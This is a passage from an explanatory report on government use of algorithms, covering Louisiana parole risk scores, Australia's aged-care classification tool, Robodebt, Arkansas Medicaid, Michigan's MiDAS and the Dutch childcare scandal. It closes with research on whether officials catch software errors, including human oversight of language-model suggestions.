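A law that took effect on 1 August 2024 ended that choice. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024), the board may grant parole only to prisoners whom an approved risk instrument rates as low risk. Prisoners must also have a clean disciplinary record for 36 months, complete any required treatment and finish an education or job skills programme. The board's vote must be unanimous. The low-risk clause seems to be older than the act, because the bill, *SB No. 5*, reletters it as an existing provision. Before the act, it had apparently applied only to some cases.

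Calvin Alexander lost his parole hearing because of the new law. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year drug sentence. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean record in prison. Two months before the hearing, officials wrote that his moderate risk rating made him ineligible. ProPublica found that he had the same TIGER score as Allen and a similar criminal history.

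Alexander could do nothing to improve his rating, even though the act calls for prisoners to reform. Most of TIGER's inputs concern the past, such as work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole revocations, and none of them measures what a prisoner has done to rehabilitate himself. Parole violations weigh heavily, and Alexander had broken his parole on a 1994 conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew.

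The design also misuses risk scores, which may correctly predict that 40 of 100 similar prisoners will reoffend without identifying which 40. A board can at least look for signs that distinguish them, while an automatic bar keeps all 100 in prison. Seven experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores this way.

The number of cases before the board had already fallen by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023 when the act's sponsor, Senator Patrick McMath, argued that hopeless applications were crowding out deserving ones. The act also shifts power to the corrections secretary, who chooses the risk instrument because the act doesn't name TIGER. The secretary could presumably change who qualifies by choosing a different instrument, without a new vote in the legislature.

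Parole has since become rare. The board freed 185 prisoners in the first two years of Governor Jeff Landry's term, down from 858 in the two years before, according to Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026). Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. At the board's earlier grant rate, 714 hearings would have freed about 340 people. Fewer hearings therefore account for roughly three-quarters of the drop, and a stricter board, most of whose members Landry appointed, accounts for the rest.

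TIGER accounts for an unknown share of the missing hearings. The longer disciplinary requirement also excluded people, and the board's director told ProPublica that a 2017 reform had already led to the release of many of the easier cases. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores between August and mid-December 2024, which is the most direct evidence of TIGER's effect. That count excludes prisoners who never had a hearing scheduled. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though some were ineligible for parole anyway.

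Several legal scholars think the act may be unconstitutional, because the US Constitution forbids states from increasing a punishment retroactively. The legislature's *Act No. 158* (2025) extended the 36-month disciplinary requirement to more routes to parole and left the low-risk condition unchanged. The charity Parole Project, in *Advancing Reentry* (2026), saw no broad change in the legislature's direction in the 2026 session.

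Even so, the group subject to the score will shrink. *Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024) abolished parole, with some exceptions, for offences committed from 1 August 2024, so most new prisoners will have no parole hearing for a score to block.

### Michigan plans to score prisoners continuously

Michigan's corrections department plans to use software that predicts violence to help assign prisoners to one of four security levels during their sentences. The department developed the software with the nonprofit Recidiviz. Mathews (2026), in *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, reported that the department had scheduled a pilot for 1 December 2026 in selected men's prisons. A prisoner's security level determines how freely he can move around and may affect his access to job training or higher education.

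Violence is a problem in these prisons. The guards' union complained in March that the state was holding dangerous prisoners at security levels too low for their behaviour, CBS News reported. The department expects the new system to predict future violence about 30 percent more accurately than the old one. It made that forecast before the pilot, and the figure means little without the old system's accuracy for comparison.

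Unlike TIGER, the Michigan system is meant to reflect current behaviour, with reviews that use new data as they arrive instead of on a fixed schedule, so a prisoner should be able to earn a lower level. The data about the prisoner may change every day while the rule that converts them into a score stays the same, so frequent rescoring does not in itself make the software a self-optimising model.

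FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan prisons using AI to determine inmate potential for violence* reports that prisoners will receive a level based on the program's determination. The department is delegating the decision itself unless staff can easily choose another level, in which case the program only sets a default.

The pilot will also be difficult to evaluate, because a prisoner's security level affects the behaviour the score is meant to predict. Guards watch high-security prisoners more closely and may record more of their misconduct, which could keep their scores high. Tight restrictions may prevent an assault, making a correct prediction look wrong. Comparing similar prisoners on either side of a cut-off, as Stevenson and Doleac did in Virginia, would help separate the effect of the security level from the prisoner's own risk.

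## What happened when algorithms allocated benefits and care?

In Australia, software decides how much home care the government will fund for an older person and how urgently that person needs it. An assessor visits the person and enters their answers to a set of questions. Since 1 November 2025, assessors have had no power to change the result. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded a year later that the health department had run the system unreasonably. Nobody outside the government has yet shown how often the software gets the level of care wrong.

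More is known about four older systems, whose calculations were mostly simple. Robodebt billed Australians for welfare debts they did not owe, an Arkansas formula cut disabled people's home care, a Michigan program accused unemployed people of fraud, and the Dutch tax administration reclaimed childcare benefit from thousands of innocent parents.

### From an interview to a budget

Suppose the 82-year-old woman from the first section lives in Melbourne and applies to Support at Home, the national home care programme. An assessor interviews her and fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire about her physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. It contains 11 clinically validated tests, including scales for mobility, incontinence and depression, and the assessor uses whichever apply. One algorithm then sets her funding classification, and another sets her priority category,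 which affects how long she waits.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) lists eight classifications for ongoing care, each with a quarterly budget, and three for short-term care. *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire*, an article in the Hindustan Times, gives annual budgets of A$10,731 for level 1 and A$78,106 for level 8. A one-level error can cost a person A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

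The classification algorithm has three layers, according to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The first covers what the woman can do for herself, such as washing and dressing. The second covers how well her needs are already met, which presumably includes help from her daughter. The third adds "compounding factors" that make her case more complex than someone else's with the same abilities and help.

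The Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out the first two layers but omit the regression equations that make up the third. These equations are weighted sums whose weights normally come from data. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* calls all three layers together a "rules-based algorithm". That seems fair for most of it, though the third layer is closer to a small learned model that stays fixed until the department changes it.

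Ideally, the designers of such a tool would assess many people, record what care they turned out to need, and check whether that care worked. The Hindustan Times article found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Experts instead estimated how much support a person with given answers would need. At best, the algorithm can therefore reproduce the opinions of experts, who disagree with one another.

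### Why assessors lost the override

Just before Support at Home began, the department changed the manual that assessors follow. From 1 November 2025, assessors could override the algorithm's result only to recommend short-term care or a place in a residential home, so they could no longer move somebody from level 3 to level 4. The override button stayed in the software, and assessors still had to give a reason for using it, but the department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with their employers.

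An official called an assessment delegate still formally approves each classification, but for ongoing home care the delegate must approve the level the algorithm produced. Dutch grant officers in the early 1980s similarly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal.

The department's first reason was legal. It argued in its talking points that section 81-10 of the rules prescribes the criteria for each level and leaves no room to approve a different one. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that section 81-10 does not mention overrides. The senator, who sits on the parliamentary committee that scrutinises such rules, said nobody had suggested to the committee that guidelines would prevent assessors from overruling the result. The Ombudsman agrees with the department that assessors have no legal power to do so, but the committee apparently had no warning of this when it examined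 the rules.

The department also argued that fairness requires giving people with similar needs the same funding. If assessors used their own discretion, one might place a woman at level 3 and another might place her at level 5. The old Dutch student grants office shows why this argument is strong, but consistency only helps if the algorithm's questions cover everything that matters.

The last reason was money. The department has said that funds are limited and that a standard method shares them equitably. If the budget is fixed, raising one person's level of help leaves less for others. But the shortage may not be purely financial. According to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, the MP Rebekha Sharkie told parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, while more than 106,000 people were waiting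 for their approved level of help. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed providers' limited capacity.

### What the trial data could support

The algorithm's data came from a three-month pilot in 2023 that collected 22,002 assessments. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data for the department, mainly to judge whether they were good enough for a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It advised running a classification system for a while without letting it affect anyone's funding. The review's scope did not include whether the algorithm would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

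Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. The depression scale and the two incontinence scales were each completed by fewer than 3 percent of participants, or at most about 660 people, probably because few people met the criteria for taking them. Assessors also rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them. Critics now say that the algorithm underrates people with dementia or mental illness, and the thin data make this complaint more plausible, though they don't prove it.

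### Complaints and reviews

A person who disagrees with a classification has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. About 800 people had asked for a review by April 2026. The Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests: reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, applicants withdrew 215 requests, and the other 102 requests had no legal standing.

Reviewers changed 59 percent of the 224 decisions they judged. This high rate can't be applied to everyone the tool has assessed, because people who are content with their level don't ask for a review. The figures also don't distinguish errors in the formula from wrong answers entered into it. If reviewers have to apply the same criteria as the algorithm, many of the changes may be corrections to the answers.

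Other evidence comes from interested parties or single cases. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, told the government of more than 150 people with incorrect results. Providers earn more when their clients receive more funding, though this doesn't make the examples false. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports one family's complaint to the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it was turned into a prescriptive algorithm.

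The government has also made exceptions to its system, including a special provision for people with motor neurone disease and a temporary arrangement for assessing some people twice. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, took these as an admission that the tool does not work. They at least show that the government did not trust the tool's result in every case.

### The Ombudsman's report

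The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a report on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that assessors could not correct a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and that public information did not adequately explain how answers produced results. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the earlier scandal. One called for plain-language explanations, publication of the algorithms and a way to seek review, and the other called for a body to audit automated decisions.

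Anderson also said the department did not "understand key components of the legal framework it created", according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the department had not checked that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications. This weakens the department's assurance that clinical judgement still enters the process through the answers.

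The department replied that it had tested the questions in the 2023 pilot and had used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the classification algorithm. But the Ombudsman pointed out that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Nobody can tell from the 200,000 assessments whether people received the right level without comparing the results with independent clinical judgement or with how those people later fared.

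The Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how many people received a wrong one. Its findings concern law, explanation and oversight, so they support changing who makes the final decision, but they can't settle whether the formula allocates too little.

According to the report, the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. In an internal email in October 2025, an official had written that independent experts could examine the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". Both statements can be true. The formula was simple enough for an expert to check, but the department had not published all of it, so outsiders could not.

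The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, shortly before the report appeared. Anderson welcomed the release, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce a person's result.

### Attempts to restore human judgement

The Senate had already voted on 2 July 2026 to restore the override, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill would let assessors overturn a result that understated a person's needs or priority. It would also require more transparent decision notices and allow backdated reassessments for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025. Because the override would mainly raise people's funding, it would probably cost more than a power to correct errors in both directions.

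In August the Senate went further and passed a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool, according to the party's *Labor humiliation* (2026). The motion does not bind the government, and the July bill had not changed the law by the time of the Ombudsman's report. Anderson recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only noted this recommendation. A Senate committee has also called for a legal change to allow human intervention at the point of assessment.

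The government prefers a narrower remedy. It expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, which will let assessors refer doubtful cases to the department. The assessor who met the woman in her kitchen could then flag her case but still not decide it, and Anderson doubted that this would be enough. The government has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027. If the reviewers compare the algorithms' results with clinical judgement, they could provide the missing error rate.

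### Robodebt turned yearly pay into fortnightly debts

The four earlier cases are well documented because the systems failed, so they aren't evidence of how often such systems fail. They do show how a wrong decision comes about and how long it can go uncorrected.

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, the welfare agency compared the earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records. When the two differed and the person did not supply payslips, the agency divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. This method, called income averaging, is reliable only for people with a steady income.

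In a simplified, invented example, a man has no work from July to December and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. In January he finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming and works until the end of June. He has reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

His annual income is 13 × $2,000, or $26,000, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. Suppose the benefit falls by 60 cents for every dollar earned above $150. On an income of $1,000 a fortnight, it would fall by 0.6 × $850, or $510, leaving him $90. The program therefore calculates that the agency overpaid him by $510 in each of the 13 fortnights when he was out of work, and he receives a bill for $6,630.

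Officials had sometimes used averages before, but they had also checked with employers. Without that step, the agency went from about 20,000 such interventions a year to as many as 20,000 a week. People now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from jobs they had left years earlier.

The problem became public around the end of 2016, when people who received the letters began comparing them online and in the press. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against these rulings or change the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not cite them. The Royal Commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan did not fit the law.

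When it approved a class action settlement in 2021, the Federal Court put the unlawful debts claimed from about 433,000 people at A$1.76 billion or more. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. Two mothers told the Royal Commission that their sons had killed themselves while being pursued for debts.

The government conceded in court in late 2019 that one such debt was unlawful, and later refunded the money. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Refunds did not solve everyone's problems. A 2021 Ombudsman's report, excerpted on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2021), describes complaints about missing records, slow reassessments, interest charges and bankruptcy.

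### Arkansas cut home care with a formula nobody had explained

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled or elderly person received under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state then adopted an algorithm that sorted people into 23 groups using a long questionnaire. Each group had a fixed number of hours, and nurses could not add any. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help getting out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

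Some of the reductions resulted from the design, because only about 60 of the answers and scores affected the result. One assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, which was literally true but lowered the person's score. Other reductions came from mistakes by the company that wrote the software. It used a version that did not account for diabetes properly, and it coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

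These errors came to light because people whose care hours had fallen called Legal Aid of Arkansas. The nurses could tell them only that the computer had decided. Legal Aid's lawyer Kevin De Liban obtained the algorithm through litigation and worked through clients' scores by hand. Some errors came out only when the experts behind the system had to explain it in court.

Nearly half of the roughly 8,000 people in the programme lost hours of care, while many others gained some. The state could therefore argue, as the Australian department does, that it was allocating care more consistently, but that argument could not justify the coding errors.

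The courts decided the cases on procedural grounds and did not have to rule on whether an algorithm should set a person's hours of care. A federal judge found in 2016 that the state's notices did not adequately explain the reductions. In a separate case, a state judge temporarily blocked the formula in 2017 because the agency had not properly told the public about the change before adopting it, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order. The state judge struck down the rule in May 2018 and also blocked the agency's attempt to bring the formula back as an emergency rule. The agency moved to a different assessment system in 2019.

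### Michigan treated silence as fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. It compared what claimants had said with what employers had reported. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire asking, in effect, whether they had misled the agency on purpose. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without any official reviewing the case.

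A discrepancy can have many innocent causes, such as an employer's typing error, and fraud requires intent. The program inferred intent when a person didn't answer its questionnaire. But it often posted the questionnaire to an online account that the person had stopped using when the benefits ended, so many people never saw it. Claimants' lawyers also alleged that MiDAS spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks, the same error as in Robodebt.

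The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest. A person accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 in repayment and penalties before interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took the money. Legal clinics saw the pattern in their cases, and claimants sued in federal court in 2015.

The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made with no human involvement and found that 93 percent were wrong. It also reviewed about 31,000 cases in which staff had played some part, and 44 percent of those were wrong. In total, roughly 35,000 accusations were false. Human involvement seems to have reduced errors considerably, although the two groups may have differed in other ways, and 44 percent is still an unacceptable error rate.

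Michigan stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. The state's supreme court ruled in 2022 that the victims could also seek damages, which led to the $20 million settlement that Dedyaev describes.

### The Dutch tax office reclaimed everything

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and pay part of the cost themselves. This benefit is separate from child benefit, for which decisions are mostly automated. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the tax administration, which pays childcare benefit, reclaimed the whole year's amount if parents could not prove that they had paid their full share. Parents who had received €10,000 but could prove they had paid only €400 of their €500 share might have to repay all €10,000.

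From 2013, a risk model helped choose which applicants to check. It scored applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model learned from past applications that the administration had classed as correct or incorrect. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International called it a self-learning black box. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the official who received a case was not told why its score was high.

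The model therefore influenced who came under suspicion, and the reclaim rule made the consequences ruinous. The rule did not depend on software, and officials also applied it in fraud investigations unrelated to the model. In one, they stopped payments to hundreds of families who used the same childminding agency.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of these families, fought their cases for years. In 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of the families. Two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws uncovered much of what else had happened. When parents asked for their files, some received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until it reversed its position in October 2019.

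Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 victims. Many lost their homes or jobs, or went deep into debt. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed these parents, and the government resigned the next month. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for using nationality data in an unlawful and discriminatory way.

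### Why simple rules stayed hidden

Complexity explains less here than Burrell's other two sources of opacity. Robodebt's central error was a division by 26, and MiDAS treated an unanswered letter as an admission of fraud. Lawyers could work through the Arkansas formula by hand once they had it. Only the Dutch risk model may have been hard to explain even with full access, and it did not include the rule that ruined the parents.

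Secrecy and law did much more to hide the errors. The Australian tribunal's rulings on averaging were not published, Arkansas changed its method without proper public notice, and Dutch officials blacked out the files. A court can also make a bad rule harder to challenge by approving it, as the Dutch court did for years. Publishing the rules would not have been enough in that case, because parents could know exactly why they owed the money and still lose in court.

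The three debt and fraud systems also made accused people prove that the accusation was wrong. This hides errors from the agency, because its records don't distinguish someone who has lost an old payslip from someone who has no defence. Managers may then be reassured by a low rate of successful challenges when they should worry that people can't prove the errors.

Australia's care tool isn't used to accuse anyone, and its assessors at least meet the person being assessed. But people have only 28 days to dispute a classification, and they often don't know which answers produced it. In Arkansas, people needed a lawyer, a lawsuit and the formula itself to find out which answers had produced their results.

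## Do officials overrule the software when it is wrong?

A common remedy for failures like those in Michigan and Arkansas is to have an official review the software's output. The Australian Ombudsman recommended something similar for home care. Review helps only if the official can tell when the software is wrong and then overrules it.

Officials sometimes overrule the software when it is wrong. In the most informative field study, child-welfare staff rejected false warnings more often than warnings in general, but still acted on more than half of the false ones. They did best when they could check the original records. Most public bodies that use such software could find out how well their own staff catch its errors, but they tend to quote the share of outputs that staff accept, which doesn't measure this.

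### Trusting too much, too little or selectively

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calls omission and commission errors. A planning officer makes an omission error by overlooking a protected tree that the software didn't list, and a commission error by refusing a loft because the software's draft misstates its height, even though the drawing shows the correct one.

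The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice from software, often after seeing it make a mistake. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in cockpits, hospitals and control rooms, where there is a fact to establish, and aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where any method is often wrong. A risk score is such a forecast, whereas checking a loft's height establishes a fact.

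A third pattern is selective adherence, or following advice when it fits a prejudice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly, along with evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

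In the first experiment, 605 people followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. The second, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept an unfavourable prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. That experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefit scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made officials more alert to discrimination.

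These results come from comparing an algorithm with an expert, so they show only whether people trust machines more than other people. People may still trust both too much. Civil servants may also answer a survey more carefully than they handle files on a busy day. In real courtrooms, Virginia's judges were more likely to disregard a high risk score when the defendant was white.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Officers like these may well catch a bad recommendation when their own judgement is sound, but a good recommendation won't help much when their judgement is wrong.

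### Child-welfare staff and the faulty scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scores each report of abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The score is based on administrative records, such as a family's earlier contact with child welfare and the courts. If the model predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". Staff can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

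A technical fault made the software read some records as zeros, so staff saw wrong scores for real families. No researcher could ethically have caused these errors deliberately. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out the correct scores and compared them with what the staff did.

Staff investigated 66 percent of all cases that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57 percent of those that should not have had the label. Nobody had told them which labels were wrong, so they must have noticed something in the calls or the records. The difference is modest, though, and they still followed most of the wrong labels.

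Hotline staff were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and only around 30 percent of the others. Social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the cases scored too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest, which suggests that the staff's concern was justified.

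The 57 percent is not an error rate, because the score was only one consideration and a family with a false label might have needed a visit anyway. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. A more important limit is that the "right" score was only what the model would have produced with correct data. The study shows that people can notice a malfunction, which is easier than noticing that a correctly working model has misjudged a family.

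De-Arteaga and colleagues think the working conditions explain much of the result. Staff heard the calls themselves and could look up the original records, which were still correct. They had also learned to do the job without a score, and nobody knows whether people hired later would do as well. The tool did not explain its scores. Showing its inputs might have exposed the fault sooner, but it might also have persuaded staff they didn't need to open the records.

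### A randomised trial of a bail score

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether showing a judge the Public Safety Assessment improves the judge's decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first field experiment of its kind. The assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns these estimates into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The researchers randomly chose the hearings in which the judge saw the assessment.

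*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares a judge's decisions with and without the software's recommendation. The decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of the 948 cases where the judge saw it and 69.9 percent of the 943 cases where the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by less than 6 percentage points, though the 75.5 percent figure alone could suggest that the judge deferred to the software far more often.

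Accuracy is harder to measure. A judge can err by releasing someone who goes on to offend, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, which requires no upfront payment. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake directly, because those people did not get a signature bond.

Randomisation avoids this problem. Suppose that w people in every 100 would behave well on a signature bond. Apart from chance differences, w is the same whether or not the judge sees the score. If the judge gives signature bonds to r of these people, the other w − r wrongly face cash bail. If another b people get signature bonds and then offend, the judge makes b + w − r mistakes per 100 cases.

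In an invented example of 100 cases, w people would behave well if given a signature bond. Without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 60 of them and to 15 people who offend. The judge therefore wrongly denies w − 60 bonds and wrongly grants 15, which is w − 45 mistakes in total. With the score, the numbers are 62 and 14, and the total is w − 48. The score prevents three mistakes per 100 cases, whatever the value of w.

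In the real trial, showing the judge the recommendation did not change the error rate. Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because the formula recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have offended. The judge often overrode the recommendation and was, on the whole, right to do so.

The trial covers one county, and the analysis uses interim data. The judge saw the score in only about half of the cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges as responding more to a score the more often they see it, so a trial like this could understate the score's influence after full adoption.

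### When the software writes the answer

A language model can give an official a complete answer with reasons, which may be harder to doubt than a number. Much of the recent evidence comes from people whose work is similar to that of officials.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps. A control group worked alone, while the others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers set these suggestions in advance so that between 53 and 100 percent were correct.

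Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions answered 49 percent of the questions correctly. Those with suggestions from the best chatbots, which were at least 96 percent accurate, scored 27 percentage points higher. But wrong suggestions lowered caseworkers' accuracy, even on easy questions they could usually answer alone, where it fell by two-thirds.

The caseworkers also turned down good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored 65 percent, compared with 22 percent for the control group. Copying every answer would have earned them 100 percent. The same people could trust the chatbot too much on some questions and too little on others. Allegheny's staff had caught errors mainly by looking things up, which the researchers had asked these caseworkers not to do.

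Reviewers seem to do better when the software's answer is easy to check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed cases in which the defendant had never responded. The AI assistant assessed whether each legal requirement was met and quoted the passages in the court filings supporting each assessment. On requirements that involved a lot of searching through documents, errors fell by up to 62 percent and review time by up to 34 percent, though typical reductions were smaller.

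Withholding the software's verdict may be better still. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims on which a model had low confidence. Seeing only the evidence the model had gathered raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on claims the model had classified correctly, and did not lower it on those the model had classified wrongly. Some other forms of help were more useful when the model was right but more harmful when it was wrong, so they produced no overall gain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people who were shown the model's answers to difficult items adopted the wrong ones more often than not. PlanAssist's officers, by contrast, start with a draft that already contains a recommendation.

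The largest experiment with actual officials, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. One group received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received the assistant with only general training, and the third received no assistant. In a district with a typical share of judges from the first group, courts resolved 6.3 percent more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges' writing improved slightly. The JudgeGPT training steered judges towards tasks such as improving their text and away from open-ended legal questions, where wrong answers are harder to detect.

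That is encouraging, but appeals can miss mistakes, since a losing party may not notice one or be able to afford a challenge. Good writing can also hide them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Polish examiners who graded legal decisions written by language models warned that the text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The models they tested are now old, but the warning applies whenever a draft's style is better than its reasoning.

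### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies and concluded that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

Some of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as European data protection law does. An agency can satisfy such a rule by having somebody approve every output without reading it. Other policies require that officials be free to override the software, but Green cites evidence that people usually override it in the wrong cases. Judges in several American jurisdictions, for example, have rejected recommendations to release defendants and so kept more people in jail. The strictest policies require "meaningful" oversight, which usually means the official must understand the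 system and weigh other information. Green objects that explanations often make people trust wrong advice more, and that automation bias persists after training.

Green argues that requiring oversight can do harm if the oversight doesn't work, because it reassures the public about tools that the government should have fixed or abandoned. In Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the accuracy of the risk score but allowed its use because judges kept their discretion. Green thinks those doubts were a reason to examine the score more closely. Oversight rules also shift blame onto frontline staff, who had no part in designing or buying the system. Agencies can then praise the software's precision and, when challenged, insist that a person makes the decision. Austria's employment service did roughly this when it called its algorithm both objective and a mere "second opinion".

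Some people do oversee algorithms well. Allegheny's staff corrected many wrong scores, and the judge in Dane County outperformed the formula. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm. They seemed to use helpful information that it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances, while weaker judges reacted to details that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) examines how the design of the system, the person in charge and the conditions they work in affect whether oversight works. Departing from a score is not always a mistake, as the leniency of Virginia's judges towards young defendants showed.

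These replies weaken the claim that people can't reliably oversee algorithms, but they do little to weaken the argument about false reassurance. Allegheny's staff could protect individual families from a bad score, but they could not fix the software. A law that only requires a human reviewer also does not provide the time, records and training that seem to have made this protection possible.

Rather than remove the reviewer, Green would require agencies to publish evidence that a tool suits its task and that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. Austria's government, by contrast, has drafted a law that would let authorities issue binding decisions that no person had reviewed, according to *No Human Required*, a critique by the campaign group epicenter.works. Michigan's experience with MiDAS is a reason for caution, because the system's fraud findings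 were wrong far more often when no official had been involved.

### Why the acceptance rate is uninformative

Officers in the PlanAssist pilots accepted more than 70 percent of its reports unchanged, but this figure doesn't show how many of the wrong reports they corrected. If software writes 1,000 drafts, 100 of them wrong, and officers change 300, they could have changed all of the wrong drafts or none of them.

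If they choose those 300 at random, about a tenth will be wrong, so they will catch about 30 errors. Skilled officers might catch 80 while changing the same number of drafts.

| | Random changes | Skilled review |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts accepted unchanged | 700 | 700 |
| Wrong drafts changed | 30 | 80 |
| Sound drafts changed | 270 | 220 |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 70 | 20 |
| Share of accepted drafts that are wrong | 10% | About 3% |

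Both offices accept 70 percent of drafts, but one lets through more than three times as many errors as the other. These figures are accurate only if officers corrected the error in every wrong draft they changed, and some might only have tidied the wording.

The rate at which staff agree with the software is also a poor warning sign. Green notes that some official guidance treats decisions as fully automated if staff agree with the software too often. Staff could satisfy such a rule by altering drafts at random. And if only 10 of the 1,000 drafts were wrong, excellent officers might accept the other 990.

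### Better tests of oversight

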